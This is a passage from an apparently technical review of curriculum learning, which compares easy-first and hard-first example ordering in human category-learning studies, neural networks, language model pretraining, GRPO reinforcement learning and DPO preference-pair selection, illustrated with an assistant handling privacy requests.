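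The model also predicts that people should start at the boundary when there is only one feature. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) reports a second task that tested this with 32 volunteers and lines that varied in a single feature. This time 56% started at the boundary and 19% worked inwards from the extremes. People apparently adjust their teaching to the number of features, which is some reason to take the habit seriously, though neither task measured learning.

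### How fast to approach the boundary

In the model, clear examples soon become less useful because a few examples rule out most irrelevant features. After four examples, two from each category, the learner can still believe that an irrelevant feature determines the category only if both positive examples lie above both negative ones on that feature, or both lie below. Two positives and two negatives can fall in six equally likely orders, and two of these meet the condition, so the feature survives with a probability of 1/3. If it survives, the gap between the two categories averages 1/5. An irrelevant feature therefore contributes 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15 on average, compared with 1/3 after the first pair.

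For *d* features and *t* examples, half from each category, the total average gap on the irrelevant features is

c = 2(d − 1) / [(t + 1) × N],

where N is the number of ways to choose which half of the examples are positive (2 for two examples, 6 for four, 20 for six). With ten features, c falls from 3 to 0.6, then to 0.13 and 0.03 over the first four pairs. The learner becomes less and less likely to follow the wrong feature. Most of its remaining errors come from the wide gap on the right one, and only examples closer to the boundary can narrow that gap. If the teacher stayed at the extremes, the expected error after four pairs would be 26%. Moving inwards at the best pace brings it down to 11%.

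The number of features determines this pace. The table gives the best position of the positive example in each pair, calculated from Khan and colleagues' formulas. The boundary is at 0.50, and the negative example is equally far from it on the other side.

| Pair | 2 features | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Third | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
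| Fourth | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Fifth | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Each new pair shrinks c by a factor of between four and five, so ten times as many features requires only about one and a half more pairs. This would help developers, who can't count the features of a request, but only if the irrelevant features vary independently of the category. If every improper request in the early examples is rude, adding more examples like them won't rule out rudeness as what makes a request improper.

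People also learn far more slowly than the model does. After twelve examples, the chance that a given irrelevant feature still separates the categories is 2 in 924, so a learner with perfect perception and memory would have identified the horns as the relevant feature within the first dozen or so demons, however small the difference in height. The students who saw only hard examples learned nothing from 480 demons. The model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, and the number of pairs in the table doesn't indicate how many examples a person needs.

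Pashler and Mozer preferred a different explanation that depends on imperfect perception. On this view, people estimate how strongly each feature correlates with the category, but they misjudge and misremember heights. Without these errors, exaggerating the horns would make no difference, because stretching a feature doesn't change its correlation with the category. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20 pixels, a learner perceives a correlation of about 0.71 when the horns differ by 40 pixels, as they did at the start of easy-first training, and about 0.20 when they differ by 8. The weaker correlation is easy to miss among several features that each correlate slightly with the category by chance.

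A third possibility is that learners look first at whatever varies most. If so, making an irrelevant feature vary more should seriously interfere with learning, but Pashler and Mozer left that prediction for later work. Under all three explanations, the teacher should begin with large differences on the relevant feature, but the explanations differ on when it is safe to move on. In Khan and colleagues' model, that depends on how many examples the learner has seen, whereas on the perceptual account it depends on how well the learner can now detect the difference.

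There is little evidence about which pace is best for people. Pashler and Mozer compared an adaptive schedule with a fixed one only for lines, where an easy start did not help. They said it was an open question what level of accuracy a schedule should maintain. In their tone experiment, the adaptive program kept students at about 80% correct, but nothing shows that 80% is better than 70% or 90%. An adaptive schedule does have the practical advantage that the teacher doesn't need to know the number of features in advance.

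### The case for starting with hard examples

An easy start could also backfire by rewarding a rule that is too simple. Suppose every request that should clearly be declined concerns a diagnosis or a home address, and every request that should clearly be answered concerns an office phone number. An assistant that withholds anything personal will get all of them right. But it will wrongly refuse when the person who processes sick pay asks about a colleague's leave, and by then it may have had a lot of practice with the wrong rule.

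Spiering and Ashby (2008) reported evidence for this kind of harm in *Initial Training With Difficult Items Facilitates Information Integration, but Not Rule-Based Category Learning*. Participants learned categories from items ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or at random. All three orders worked equally well when a simple verbal rule separated the categories, but when the rule was difficult to put into words, people who began with the hardest items did much better than the others.

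In the second kind of task, the items were striped patterns, and the category depended on the spacing and tilt of the stripes together. A rule that used only one of these features would correctly classify all of the easy patterns, 80% of the intermediate ones and 60% of the hard ones. Spiering and Ashby explained their result with a theory called COVIS, in which people have two competing systems for learning categories. An explicit system tries out rules that can be put into words, and a procedural system gradually links items to responses without such rules. People start with the explicit system and switch when it fails. Easy patterns delay the switch because a one-feature rule works on all of them.

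Edmunds and colleagues tried to reproduce the finding. They first pointed out a problem with the original study's final test, which contained patterns of all difficulties. The hard-to-easy group had just practised easy patterns when it took the test, so it might have scored better because it ended with easy patterns, not because it started with hard ones. The second of the four blocks of trials allows a fairer comparison, because both groups then worked on the same intermediate patterns and differed only in whether they had started with easy or hard ones. In that block, Spiering and Ashby had found that the hard-to-easy group scored about 14 percentage points higher.

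For each attempt, Edmunds and colleagues calculated a *Bayes factor*, which here is the probability of the results if the reported effect is real, divided by their probability if there is no effect. By convention, a value above 3 counts as evidence for the effect and a value below 1/3 as evidence against it.

Their first experiment repeated the first two blocks of the original experiment, using 40 students. The easy-first group scored 3.5 points higher on the intermediate patterns, a difference that chance could explain. The Bayes factor was 0.07, so the results were about 14 times as probable if the order had no effect as if it had one. The second experiment replaced the stripes with plain lines that varied in length and angle, and gave a Bayes factor of 0.05.

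Students in these two experiments scored around 90% in the second block, which might have left too little room for a difference. The third experiment therefore showed each line for only 350 milliseconds and tested all levels of difficulty. Scores fell to about 80%, but the order again made no difference (Bayes factor 0.05). The fourth experiment repeated all four blocks of the original with 55 students at another university, and the Bayes factor for the second block was 0.09.

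These figures are evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but weaker evidence against a small effect. The Bayes factor stays below 1/3 for expected advantages as small as 4.6 points in the first experiment and 2 points in the second. In the final block of the fourth experiment, the hard-to-easy group led by 4.9 points, but the Bayes factor of 0.71 was inconclusive. The groups had been level in the second block, so Edmunds and colleagues thought that any real difference probably came from the easy patterns the hard-to-easy group had just practised.

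They also found a possible source of the original result. Spiering and Ashby had used a low tone to signal a correct answer and a higher, harsher one for a mistake. When Edmunds and colleagues used the same tones, a few students scored far below chance, which means they had learned the categories but pressed the wrong keys. Three of these students were in the easy-first group of the first experiment. Including them would have produced a pattern similar to Spiering and Ashby's, although not a statistically significant one. Nobody seems to know whether the original study excluded such people.

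The two-system explanation has problems of its own. In three of the experiments, Edmunds and colleagues asked participants how they had sorted the items, and all but nine could describe a strategy. The most common was a complicated rule that used both features, such as one with exceptions. Nobody reported going by feel. A defender of COVIS could reply that people made up these rules afterwards to explain what a procedural system had done. Ashby, Smith and Rosedahl (2019) continued the broader dispute by testing the rival view that people have a single learning system and that tasks without a verbal rule are just harder.

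Some researchers continued to follow the advice to begin with hard items after attempts to replicate the original finding failed. *Procedural-Memory, Working-Memory, and Declarative-Memory Skills Are Each Associated With Dimensional Integration* (2018) describes an experiment on sound categories in which every training session began near the category boundary, based on that finding.

### A chain of learners

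An older study seems to support starting with hard examples for a wider range of categories. In 1988 Lee and colleagues gave the same set of items to one person after another. The first person saw them in random order. The second began with the items the first had got wrong and then saw the rest, and the third began with the second person's mistakes. The second person generally learned faster than the first, and the third faster than the second.

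The participants took no common test afterwards, so learning can only be judged from their training scores. Those scores can be higher with a hard start even when the order has no effect on what people learn. Suppose a learner guesses throughout the first half of training and gets 50% right, whatever the items are. By the second half, in either order, the learner knows enough to score 90% on easy items and 70% on hard ones. The average is then 70% with hard items first and 60% with easy items first.

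Spiering and Ashby made this criticism themselves to set aside some of Lee and colleagues' results. COVIS predicts a hard-first advantage only for categories without a verbal rule, but the chain had shown one for categories with a simple rule as well as for tasks such as telling men's handwriting from women's. As Edmunds and colleagues note, the criticism applies equally to the results that fit COVIS. It is also unclear whether the items people got wrong were the ones near the boundary.

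Edmunds and colleagues' own experiments didn't support an easy start either. The researchers suggest that even their most similar patterns may have looked too different for the effect to appear. They also point out that both features were obvious from the beginning and that each only partly predicted the category, so students may have needed a lot of practice before they considered the two together. In terms of Khan and colleagues' model, the easy examples had no hidden feature to reveal. The worry about simple rules remains reasonable, but the experiments no longer show that starting with hard examples solves the problem.

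### More than attention

If easy examples helped only by showing people which feature to attend to, the benefit should extend to every case where that feature matters. Wisniewski and colleagues tested this with short trains of sounds that swept upwards in pitch. Participants judged whether the sweeps were fast or slow. Some trains were low in pitch (300 to 600 hertz) and others high (3,000 to 6,000 hertz), but the boundary between fast and slow was the same for both.

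Each participant practised both ranges in the same session. In one range the difference in speed began large and became smaller, and in the other it was small throughout. The low range had the easy start for half of the participants, and the high range did for the other half. Everyone knew from the instructions that speed was the relevant feature, and the question "Slow or Fast?" stayed on the screen during each trial.

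On the test, the 20 participants in the analysis did better in the range where they had started with easy differences. The advantage was about half a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). A second experiment with 18 people gave stronger evidence. A day later, they did a different task in which they heard two trains, some shorter than any in training, and picked the faster one. They again did better in the range with the easy start (p = 0.013).

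A learner who has discovered that speed matters should be able to use this in both ranges, so attention to speed can't explain the difference. Wisniewski and colleagues consider two other mechanisms. One is that easy sounds share few properties, so a learner can quickly link the distinguishing ones to the right answer, and those links then help with harder sounds. The other is that practice may change how the brain represents the sounds, so that similar ones overlap less. The experiments don't show which of these is right. They also don't separate the effect of order from the effect of hearing some easy sounds, because the other range never included any.

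The result seems to contradict Pashler and Mozer, whose students showed no gain from an easy start when they knew the relevant feature. Wisniewski and colleagues note that most of the evidence for attention comes from pictures and that hearing may work differently, but Pashler and Mozer's first experiment used tones. A simpler explanation is that this experiment could have missed a moderate gain, because its margin of uncertainty extended to 6.0 points in favour of an easy start. Wisniewski and colleagues compared each person with themselves, which makes small effects easier to detect.

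The two results also concern different kinds of learning. The students who sorted demons mainly had to find out what to do, while the listeners already knew what to do and had to get better at hearing the sounds. An assistant may need both kinds, because it has to learn that the asker's claim to the information matters and also to recognise a weak claim. If part of the benefit stays within the range where the learner practised, then clear requests about home addresses will prepare the assistant less well for borderline requests about health than clear requests about health would. This is an inference from sounds to requests, but developers could include clear cases from every area in which they expect hard ones with little effort.

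## Deciding whether a neural network needs an order

An easy start seems to help people most when it reveals a feature they would otherwise miss. A neural network learns differently, by adjusting numbers to reduce its errors, so the benefit may not carry over. In *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks*, Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by giving corresponding tasks to simulated networks and to 200 people.

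### One task, four schedules

The participants saw a cloud of 600 dots, mostly yellow or mostly blue. Some of the dots drifted together, up or down, while the rest moved at random. One key was correct for yellow dots moving up and blue dots moving down, and the other key for the two remaining combinations. Neither colour nor direction alone gave the answer, so a learner had to combine them. The networks sorted points from four noisy clusters by a rule with the same structure. More noise made either version harder, and for people more noise meant that fewer dots drifted together.

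Strittmatter and colleagues compared four schedules:

- *Rising difficulty*: the noise increased steadily during training.
- *Random order*: the same levels of noise came in random order.
- *Hard only*: the noise stayed at its highest level.
- *Partial task*: the noise varied at random, but the first examples came mostly from one half of the task, such as yellow dots, and the last ones mostly from the other half.

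Everyone then took a test of hard examples from the whole task. The table gives the share of learners who scored above 65%.

| Schedule | Networks, end of training | Networks, test | People, end of training | People, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising difficulty | 11.6% | 11.5% | 72% | 60% |
| Random order | 19.0% | 1.1% | 46% | 40% |
| Hard only | 0% | 0% | 24% | 30% |
| Partial task | 99.97% | 0% | 63% | 16% |

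Each schedule was tested on 10,000 networks that differed only in their starting parameters. On the test, rising difficulty beat random order by 0.98 standard deviations and hard-only training by 2.5. These effects look large because the standard deviation measures only the spread among nearly identical networks. Even with rising difficulty, only about one network in nine scored above 65%.

Each person had 100 training trials and 16 test trials, with 50 people on each schedule. Based on the reported regression, the odds of a correct answer after rising difficulty were about 1.6 times the odds after random order, 1.9 times those after hard-only training and 2.4 times those after the partial task. The comparison with random order (p = 0.007) matters most because those two schedules differed only in order. But the whole session took about five minutes, so the result concerns the very beginning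 of learning.

Strittmatter and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the networks continued training on hard examples. After a hundred times the length of the original schedule, the rising-difficulty networks were still ahead. After a thousand times, the networks that had started with random or hard-only training had caught up, but those that had started with the partial task were still no better than chance. Nobody has run the human version for long enough to see whether people recover.

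### Easy examples and unrepresentative ones

The partial schedule hurt performance by making the examples unrepresentative, even though they were no easier or harder on average. While nearly all the dots were yellow, direction alone gave the right key, but once most were blue, the same directions required the opposite keys. Almost every network did well at the end of training because it had learned the second half of the task, and none did well when both halves appeared again. Under rising difficulty, all four combinations of colour and direction appeared from the start, with less noise in the early examples.

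Some privacy rules have the same structure. A payroll clerk may know why an employee is on sick leave but not a customer's delivery address, while a delivery driver may know the address but not the reason for the leave. If the early examples all concern sick leave, an assistant can get every one right by answering the clerk and refusing the driver, but doing the same for addresses would be wrong both times. Clear cases of all four combinations would be just as easy and would cover the whole privacy rule.

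Developers could create the harmful version by accident. If they sort their requests by difficulty and the easiest happen to be about addresses, the curriculum starts with only part of the task. A language model is much less likely than a tiny network to get stuck permanently, but the risk is easy to avoid.

### When later training erases the easy phase

Machine learning researchers took up curricula largely because of *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio et al., 2009), which reported benefits from starting with easier examples. Later results conflicted, and some researchers recommended starting with the hardest examples. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tried to resolve the conflict in *When Do Curricula Work?* by training more than 25,000 image classifiers.

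Wu and colleagues combined 180 ways of enlarging the training set over time with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. Many of the combinations beat the average ordinary training run. But the best of so many schedules would beat that average by luck alone, so they gave ordinary training the same number of tries. No schedule was then significantly better than ordinary training, and adding examples in random order worked as well as adding them from easy to hard.

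Starting with easy examples did help when training time was tight or many labels were wrong. Ordinary training made about 100 passes through the images. When Wu and colleagues cut this to about five passes or one, easy-first schedules gained an advantage, but hard-first schedules did not. Easy-first schedules also won by a wide margin when the researchers scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels, though at two of the noise levels the best of these schedules amounted to never using the mislabelled images.

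Value training often involves few passes over the data and some doubtful labels, and ordering the examples can help in both situations. Limited training time is the better reason to use an order, because cleaning the data can't provide the same gain.

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) explains why training time matters so much. It analyses a simple model, taken from Bengio and colleagues' paper, in which only some inputs are relevant. An example is easy if the irrelevant inputs stay constant and hard if they vary. When the network uses each example only once, starting with easy examples speeds up learning but improves final accuracy only modestly. The benefit also depends on having many irrelevant inputs, much as Pashler and Mozer found with people.

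The benefit vanishes if the network trains on each stage until it stops improving. In this model the loss has a single lowest point, whose position depends only on the examples in use. A network with one parameter *w* is enough to show this. Suppose the easy examples pull *w* to 1 and the hard ones then give the loss

½(w − 3)².

Training on the hard examples takes *w* to 3 wherever it started, so the easy phase leaves no trace. Saglietti and colleagues restored the trace by adding a penalty for moving away from the result of the first stage:

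½(w − 3)² + (γ/2)(w − 1)².

The lowest point is now at *w* = (3 + γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0 it is still 3, but with γ = 1 it is 2, halfway between the two stages' solutions. In the full model, this penalty made easy-first training more accurate than training on everything at once if few of the inputs were relevant. When most inputs were relevant, splitting the examples into stages could do more harm than good.

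Common forms of RL and DPO already penalise a model for moving away from a reference model. If developers used the model trained on the clear cases as the reference when training on the borderline ones, the penalty might similarly help preserve what the model learned in the first stage. This is an inference, because the usual penalty compares the models' answers, not their parameters.

### Why size matters

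Later training does not always erase the effects of the early phase. The networks that started with the partial task didn't recover because the loss of most networks has several low points, and the first examples can determine which one a network ends up in.

*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens in the same kind of task. The smallest network that can solve it has four hidden units, and each must respond to a different one of the four clusters. If two units settle on the same cluster, at least one other cluster has no unit responding to it, and the network may never correct this. At moderate noise, an easy start made it more likely that the units would cover all four clusters. At very low noise, it made this slightly less likely, because the strong early signal drew each unit to the nearest cluster before random variation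 could move it elsewhere.

Extra units make this kind of failure rare. In a simplified model where each unit begins near one of the four clusters at random, four units cover all the clusters about 9% of the time, ten units 78% and twenty units 99%. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that with enough units, easy-first, random and hard-only training all worked about equally well. In networks that classified real images, they found that the advantage of an easy start over random order also shrank as the networks grew beyond a certain size.

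Strittmatter and colleagues used networks with only four hidden units, so we can infer little about large models from the networks' close match with human behaviour. However, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues note that curricula have helped some very large models, perhaps because even these are small compared with the difficulty of their tasks.

### Ordering text in pretraining

Experiments on language models are a better guide. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained over 200 models, mostly with half a billion parameters and on 10 billion tokens (pieces of words). They ordered web text by six measures of difficulty, including how varied its vocabulary was and how much it could be compressed. With five of the six, models trained on the easy text first were ahead until about 4 billion tokens, but most of that advantage had gone by the end of training.

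Zhang and colleagues got a more useful result when they continued training some of these models on another 10 billion tokens in random order. A model that had begun with text sorted by vocabulary scored 2.6% higher than one trained on shuffled text throughout. The gain was 3.5% if they continued from the best point of the first phase instead of its end, but 2.6% is the fairer figure because it doesn't depend on picking the best starting point. In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, the gain from this kind of warm-up was about 3.1%.

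An easy-first order might work only because the easy text is better. To check this, Zhang and colleagues took the text that some of the models had trained on before reaching their best performance, shuffled it, and trained new models on it. The new models beat those trained on ordinary random text but not those trained on the same text in order. So some of the benefit came from selecting the text and some from ordering it. Zhang and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant, since a falling rate gives late examples less influence.

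Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. All the models were trained on the same samples, either in random order or sorted by one of three measures based on the words in each sample. The smallest models got worse late in training when the order was random, and sorting the samples largely prevented this. The difference nearly disappeared at 410 million parameters and was also small at 1 billion.

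Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on one set of grammar questions, about phrases such as "at least", by an average of 14 percentage points. Sorting by the variety of verbs raised accuracy on a different set by about 9 points, though not in the model with 410 million parameters. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that the frequency order hurt accuracy because it put computer code and text built from templates first, so the models saw less ordinary language early on. If so, an order meant to reflect difficulty also sorted the text by topic. Developers who sort requests by difficulty should therefore check that each stage still covers every topic.

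### Ordering reasoning problems

Value training mostly starts from a pretrained model, so experiments on teaching such models to reason are closer to it. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems and on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The researchers could set the difficulty exactly, for example by the number of steps a solution needs. The models trained on easier levels and were then tested on harder ones.

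Mordig and colleagues compared random order with easy-first, hard-first and mixed schedules, giving each the same number of updates. No schedule was consistently better in SFT or RL. For example, before training, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 3% of the arithmetic problems that took eleven or more steps. After RL, it solved 27% if the training problems came in random order and 28% if the easy ones came first. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 44% to 87% with either order.

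This is the clearest evidence that a pretrained model may not need a curriculum. It covers only final accuracy, so an easy start could still have made learning faster. Each problem also had one correct answer, without the ambiguity of a request for private information.

Other studies found that order mattered. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports gains for small models, especially on hard and unfamiliar tasks, if the easy tasks fade out quickly. But dropping the easy tasks early may also mean training on fewer of them overall, so part of the gain could come from the mix rather than the order. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) held the mix and the amount of training constant in post-training on mathematics. Whether easy-first or hard-first worked better depended on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty, so a developer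 can't assume that a curriculum from another project will work.

Training in random order may also produce an easy-to-hard progression. According to a theoretical analysis in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a model that practises a mixture of difficulties in RL improves first on the easier problems, which lets it occasionally succeed at the next level. Progress is smooth if the levels are close together, but the model can stay stuck below a large gap for a long time. A collection with only very easy and very hard examples might therefore need intermediate ones more than it needs an order.

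### Why RL depends on difficulty

In SFT every example includes a good answer, so a model can learn from a request it has always got wrong, but in RL the model has to produce a good answer itself before training can make that answer more likely.

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a checker gives each a reward *R*, for instance 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The method then computes the *advantage* of each answer,

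A = (R − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the man who threatened the woman asks for her address, and the assistant writes eight answers. Three refuse and get a reward of 1, and five disclose the address and get 0. The average reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8 ≈ 0.48. Each refusal has an advantage of 0.625/0.48 ≈ 1.3, and each disclosure −0.375/0.48 ≈ −0.8, so the assistant becomes more likely to refuse.

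If all eight answers refuse, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to strengthen or weaken. The same happens if all eight disclose the address, even though the assistant then has the most to learn. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a group is σ multiplied by a term that depends on how the good answers differ from the bad ones. With *k* good answers out of eight, σ = √(k(8 − k))/8:

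| Good answers out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0 |

If the model gives a good answer with probability *p* each time, the chance that a group of eight contains no contrast is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

The chance that a group's answers are all right or all wrong is under 1% when the success rate *p* is 50%, about 17% when *p* is 20% or 80%, and 92% when *p* is 1% or 99%. *DRIFT* (2026), which proposes a way of adapting training to difficulty, uses this calculation to define medium difficulty as a success rate between 20% and 80%. In that range, at least 83.2% of groups contain both right and wrong answers.

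The formula gives a new view of the four requests from the earlier table. Their invented failure counts out of 64 imply these figures:

| Request | Share of right answers | Chance that a group of eight gives no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number of a public office | 91% | 45% |
| Threatened woman's address | 59% | 2% |
| Colleague's sick leave | 78% | 14% |
| Adult patient's diagnosis | 98% | 88% |

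Starting RL with the clearest cases would be a poor plan if the assistant already handles most of them. It would learn little from the phone number case and a lot from the disguised request for the address, even though people find both verdicts obvious. Developers should therefore choose RL examples by the model's current success rate, not by how clear they seem to people. People still need to check the labels, because a success rate near 50% can also mean that the checker is rewarding wrong answers half the time.

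Real collections contain many examples that give no signal. Bay and Yearick examined 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight attempts, about 44% of the problems would produce no update. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes removing such problems before training. A 7-billion-parameter model failed all 16 attempts on 21.4% of the mathematics problems and succeeded in all 16 on 32.4%, which left 46.2%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, only 37.3% remained, mostly because it solved more of the problems in every attempt.

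Larger groups make some hard examples usable. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that a group has no contrast falls from 66% with eight answers to 44% with sixteen and 4% with sixty-four, but the amount of sampling rises in proportion. A single selection of examples also doesn't last for the whole of training. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, more and more groups became useless as the model mastered its prompts. Developers can measure success rates again from time to time, or discard groups without contrast and draw new ones. In the simulation, discarding and redrawing groups led to the fastest learning but required 3.5 times as much sampling.

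Value training is more complicated because a judge often scores answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. Suppose all eight answers politely refuse to give the address, but the judge gives four of them 0.80 and the other four 0.82 because of a detail in the wording. The standard deviation is then 0.01, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half of the answers had given the address away. Training would push the assistant toward the higher-scoring wording, even though it already handled the request well. Developers can prevent this by skipping groups in which every answer is acceptable, or by using pass or fail where the verdict is clear.

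## Choosing which preference pairs to train on

In RL, a model learns from a request only if some of its answers are better than others. A preference pair always contains a better and a worse answer, so researchers can train one model on easy pairs and another on hard pairs, then compare them. These are the most direct comparisons of easy and hard examples in any form of value training, but their results conflict.

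### How DPO weights a pair

DPO adjusts the model to reduce the same loss that can serve as a measure of difficulty,

L = −log σ(Δ),

where Δ is the implicit reward margin multiplied by the constant β. It is positive if training has moved the model towards the answer marked as better, and negative if it has moved the model towards the other one. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the update from one pair into two factors. One is a direction, which makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The other is a weight,

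σ(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ),

which determines how strongly the pair pulls in that direction.

| Δ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Suppose the assistant already favours refusing to give out the threatened woman's address, by a gap of 2. If the dataset marks the refusal as better, the weight is 0.12, and training on the pair changes the assistant little. If an annotator believed the man's story and marked the disclosure as better, Δ is −2 and the weight is 0.88. The mislabelled pair then has about seven times as much influence on training as the correct one, and that influence weakens only if the assistant learns the mistake.

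A few such errors don't reverse what the assistant learns. If one of ten nearly identical pairs is mislabelled, the nine correct pairs lose weight and the wrong one gains it as the assistant improves. At a gap of 2.2, each correct pair has a weight of 0.1 and the wrong one has a weight of 0.9, so the nine together balance the wrong one and the assistant stops improving. It still prefers the refusal, though less strongly than it would with clean labels. If most of the ten labels were wrong, it would learn to disclose the address.

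The contrast in weights is often milder in practice. Gao and colleagues, who set β to 0.01, counted a pair as learned once Δ stayed above 0.4. A pair with a Δ of 0.4 still has a weight of 0.40, compared with 0.60 for a pair with a Δ of −0.4.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues ran DPO on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used two collections of preference pairs, UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs) and a cleaner one from Argilla (about 7,000). When they trained on all the pairs in order from lowest loss to highest, performance rose at first and then fell as training reached the hard pairs.

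Gao and colleagues then trained on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 general questions. The *win rate* is the share of questions on which a judge model picks the tested model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral-7B's win rate was 12.5% after ordinary DPO and 28.9% after training on the easy half. Llama-3-8B's rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Overall, they put the gain at 9 to 16 points. Judge models tend to favour long answers, and correcting for length reduces the gains to 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama.

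Examples from each level of difficulty suggest why dropping some pairs helped. In the easiest pairs, the worse answer read like an excited toddler giggling and bouncing. Pairs of medium difficulty had correct labels but required skills such as adding very large numbers or translating from Japanese into Filipino. Some of the hardest pairs had doubtful labels. One prompt asked for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The answer marked as worse only added the punctuation, while the one marked as better went on to describe the scenery at length. In another hard pair, a gushing answer about World Cup tickets was marked as better than a plain "Yes", although the model had learned from the easy pairs to avoid gushing.

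When pairs are dropped, the model can also miss what it would have learned from them. Mistral scored 30.4% on a test of school mathematics after ordinary DPO, 28.6% after training on the easiest 60% of pairs, and only 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Part of the drop came from correct answers in a chatty format that the test didn't accept, but Gao and colleagues also blame the missing mathematics pairs. Filtering a privacy dataset this way could similarly remove its borderline requests.

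Other researchers also favour easy pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found that pairs with larger and more consistent preference differences produced better reward models. Deng and colleagues select pairs with large margins for DPO and combine external scores with implicit rewards because either can be wrong.

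In ordinary datasets, hard pairs are also more likely to have wrong labels, so these results don't show whether difficulty itself does harm. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, separated difficulty from labeling errors by assuming access to an *oracle*, a reward model whose scores are treated as correct. In reward model training, DPO and GRPO, easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially with smaller models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. This is the strongest evidence that wrong labels are not the only problem with hard pairs.

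### Using hard pairs in a different way

Pang and colleagues agree that hard pairs harm DPO training. They divided UltraFeedback pairs into three levels of difficulty by the difference between the two answers' ratings, and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each level. The easier the pairs, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2.

They attribute the harm to an effect called *likelihood displacement*, which arises because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the better answer by 1 and that of the worse answer by 3. The difference grows by 2, so the loss falls, but the model is now only 37% as likely to give the better answer. This tends to happen when the answers are similar, since pushing one down also pushes down the other. If both answers politely refuse the man's request, training could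 make both less likely and shift probability to other answers, possibly including ones that give the address.

SFT avoids this because it only makes the better answer more likely. Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO on the pairs whose answers' ratings differed by at least half a point, from easy to hard, and then used SFT on the better answers from the remaining 7,387 pairs. Llama-3-8B trained this way won 36.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.8% with ordinary DPO, and its length-corrected win rate was 14.4%, against 9.4%. When they stopped after the easy pairs, the raw win rate was about the same but the length-corrected rate was lower.

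This supports keeping some hard pairs, but the advantage depends on the benchmark, the share of pairs treated as hard, and how difficulty is measured. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of general answers, the mixture scored 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%. Treating about half of the pairs as hard reduced the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 2.6%, lower than the model's win rate before any preference training. When Pang and colleagues measured difficulty with a reward model or by how similar the answers were, the length-corrected score fell below ordinary DPO's.

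Their experiments with Gao and colleagues' method, using a newer judge model, also raise doubts about the gains from dropping hard pairs. Llama-3-8B's raw win rate again rose sharply, from 16.8% to 30.4%, but after the correction for length it was slightly lower than with ordinary DPO (8.9% against 9.4%). For Mistral-7B, the raw win rate was within a point of ordinary DPO's. With a version of Llama already trained extensively to follow instructions, the method won only 1.1% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 20.3%. The collapse may come from a failed training run, but it shows that developers shouldn't count on a gain of 9 to 16 points.

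### The evidence for hard pairs

DPO's weighting can also support the opposite advice. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue that a model learns more from a pair with a gap near zero than from one with a large positive gap, because the pair has a larger weight and the model is less certain about it. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that had already undergone preference training to score every pair in four datasets, then trained other models on the 10% with the smallest gaps.

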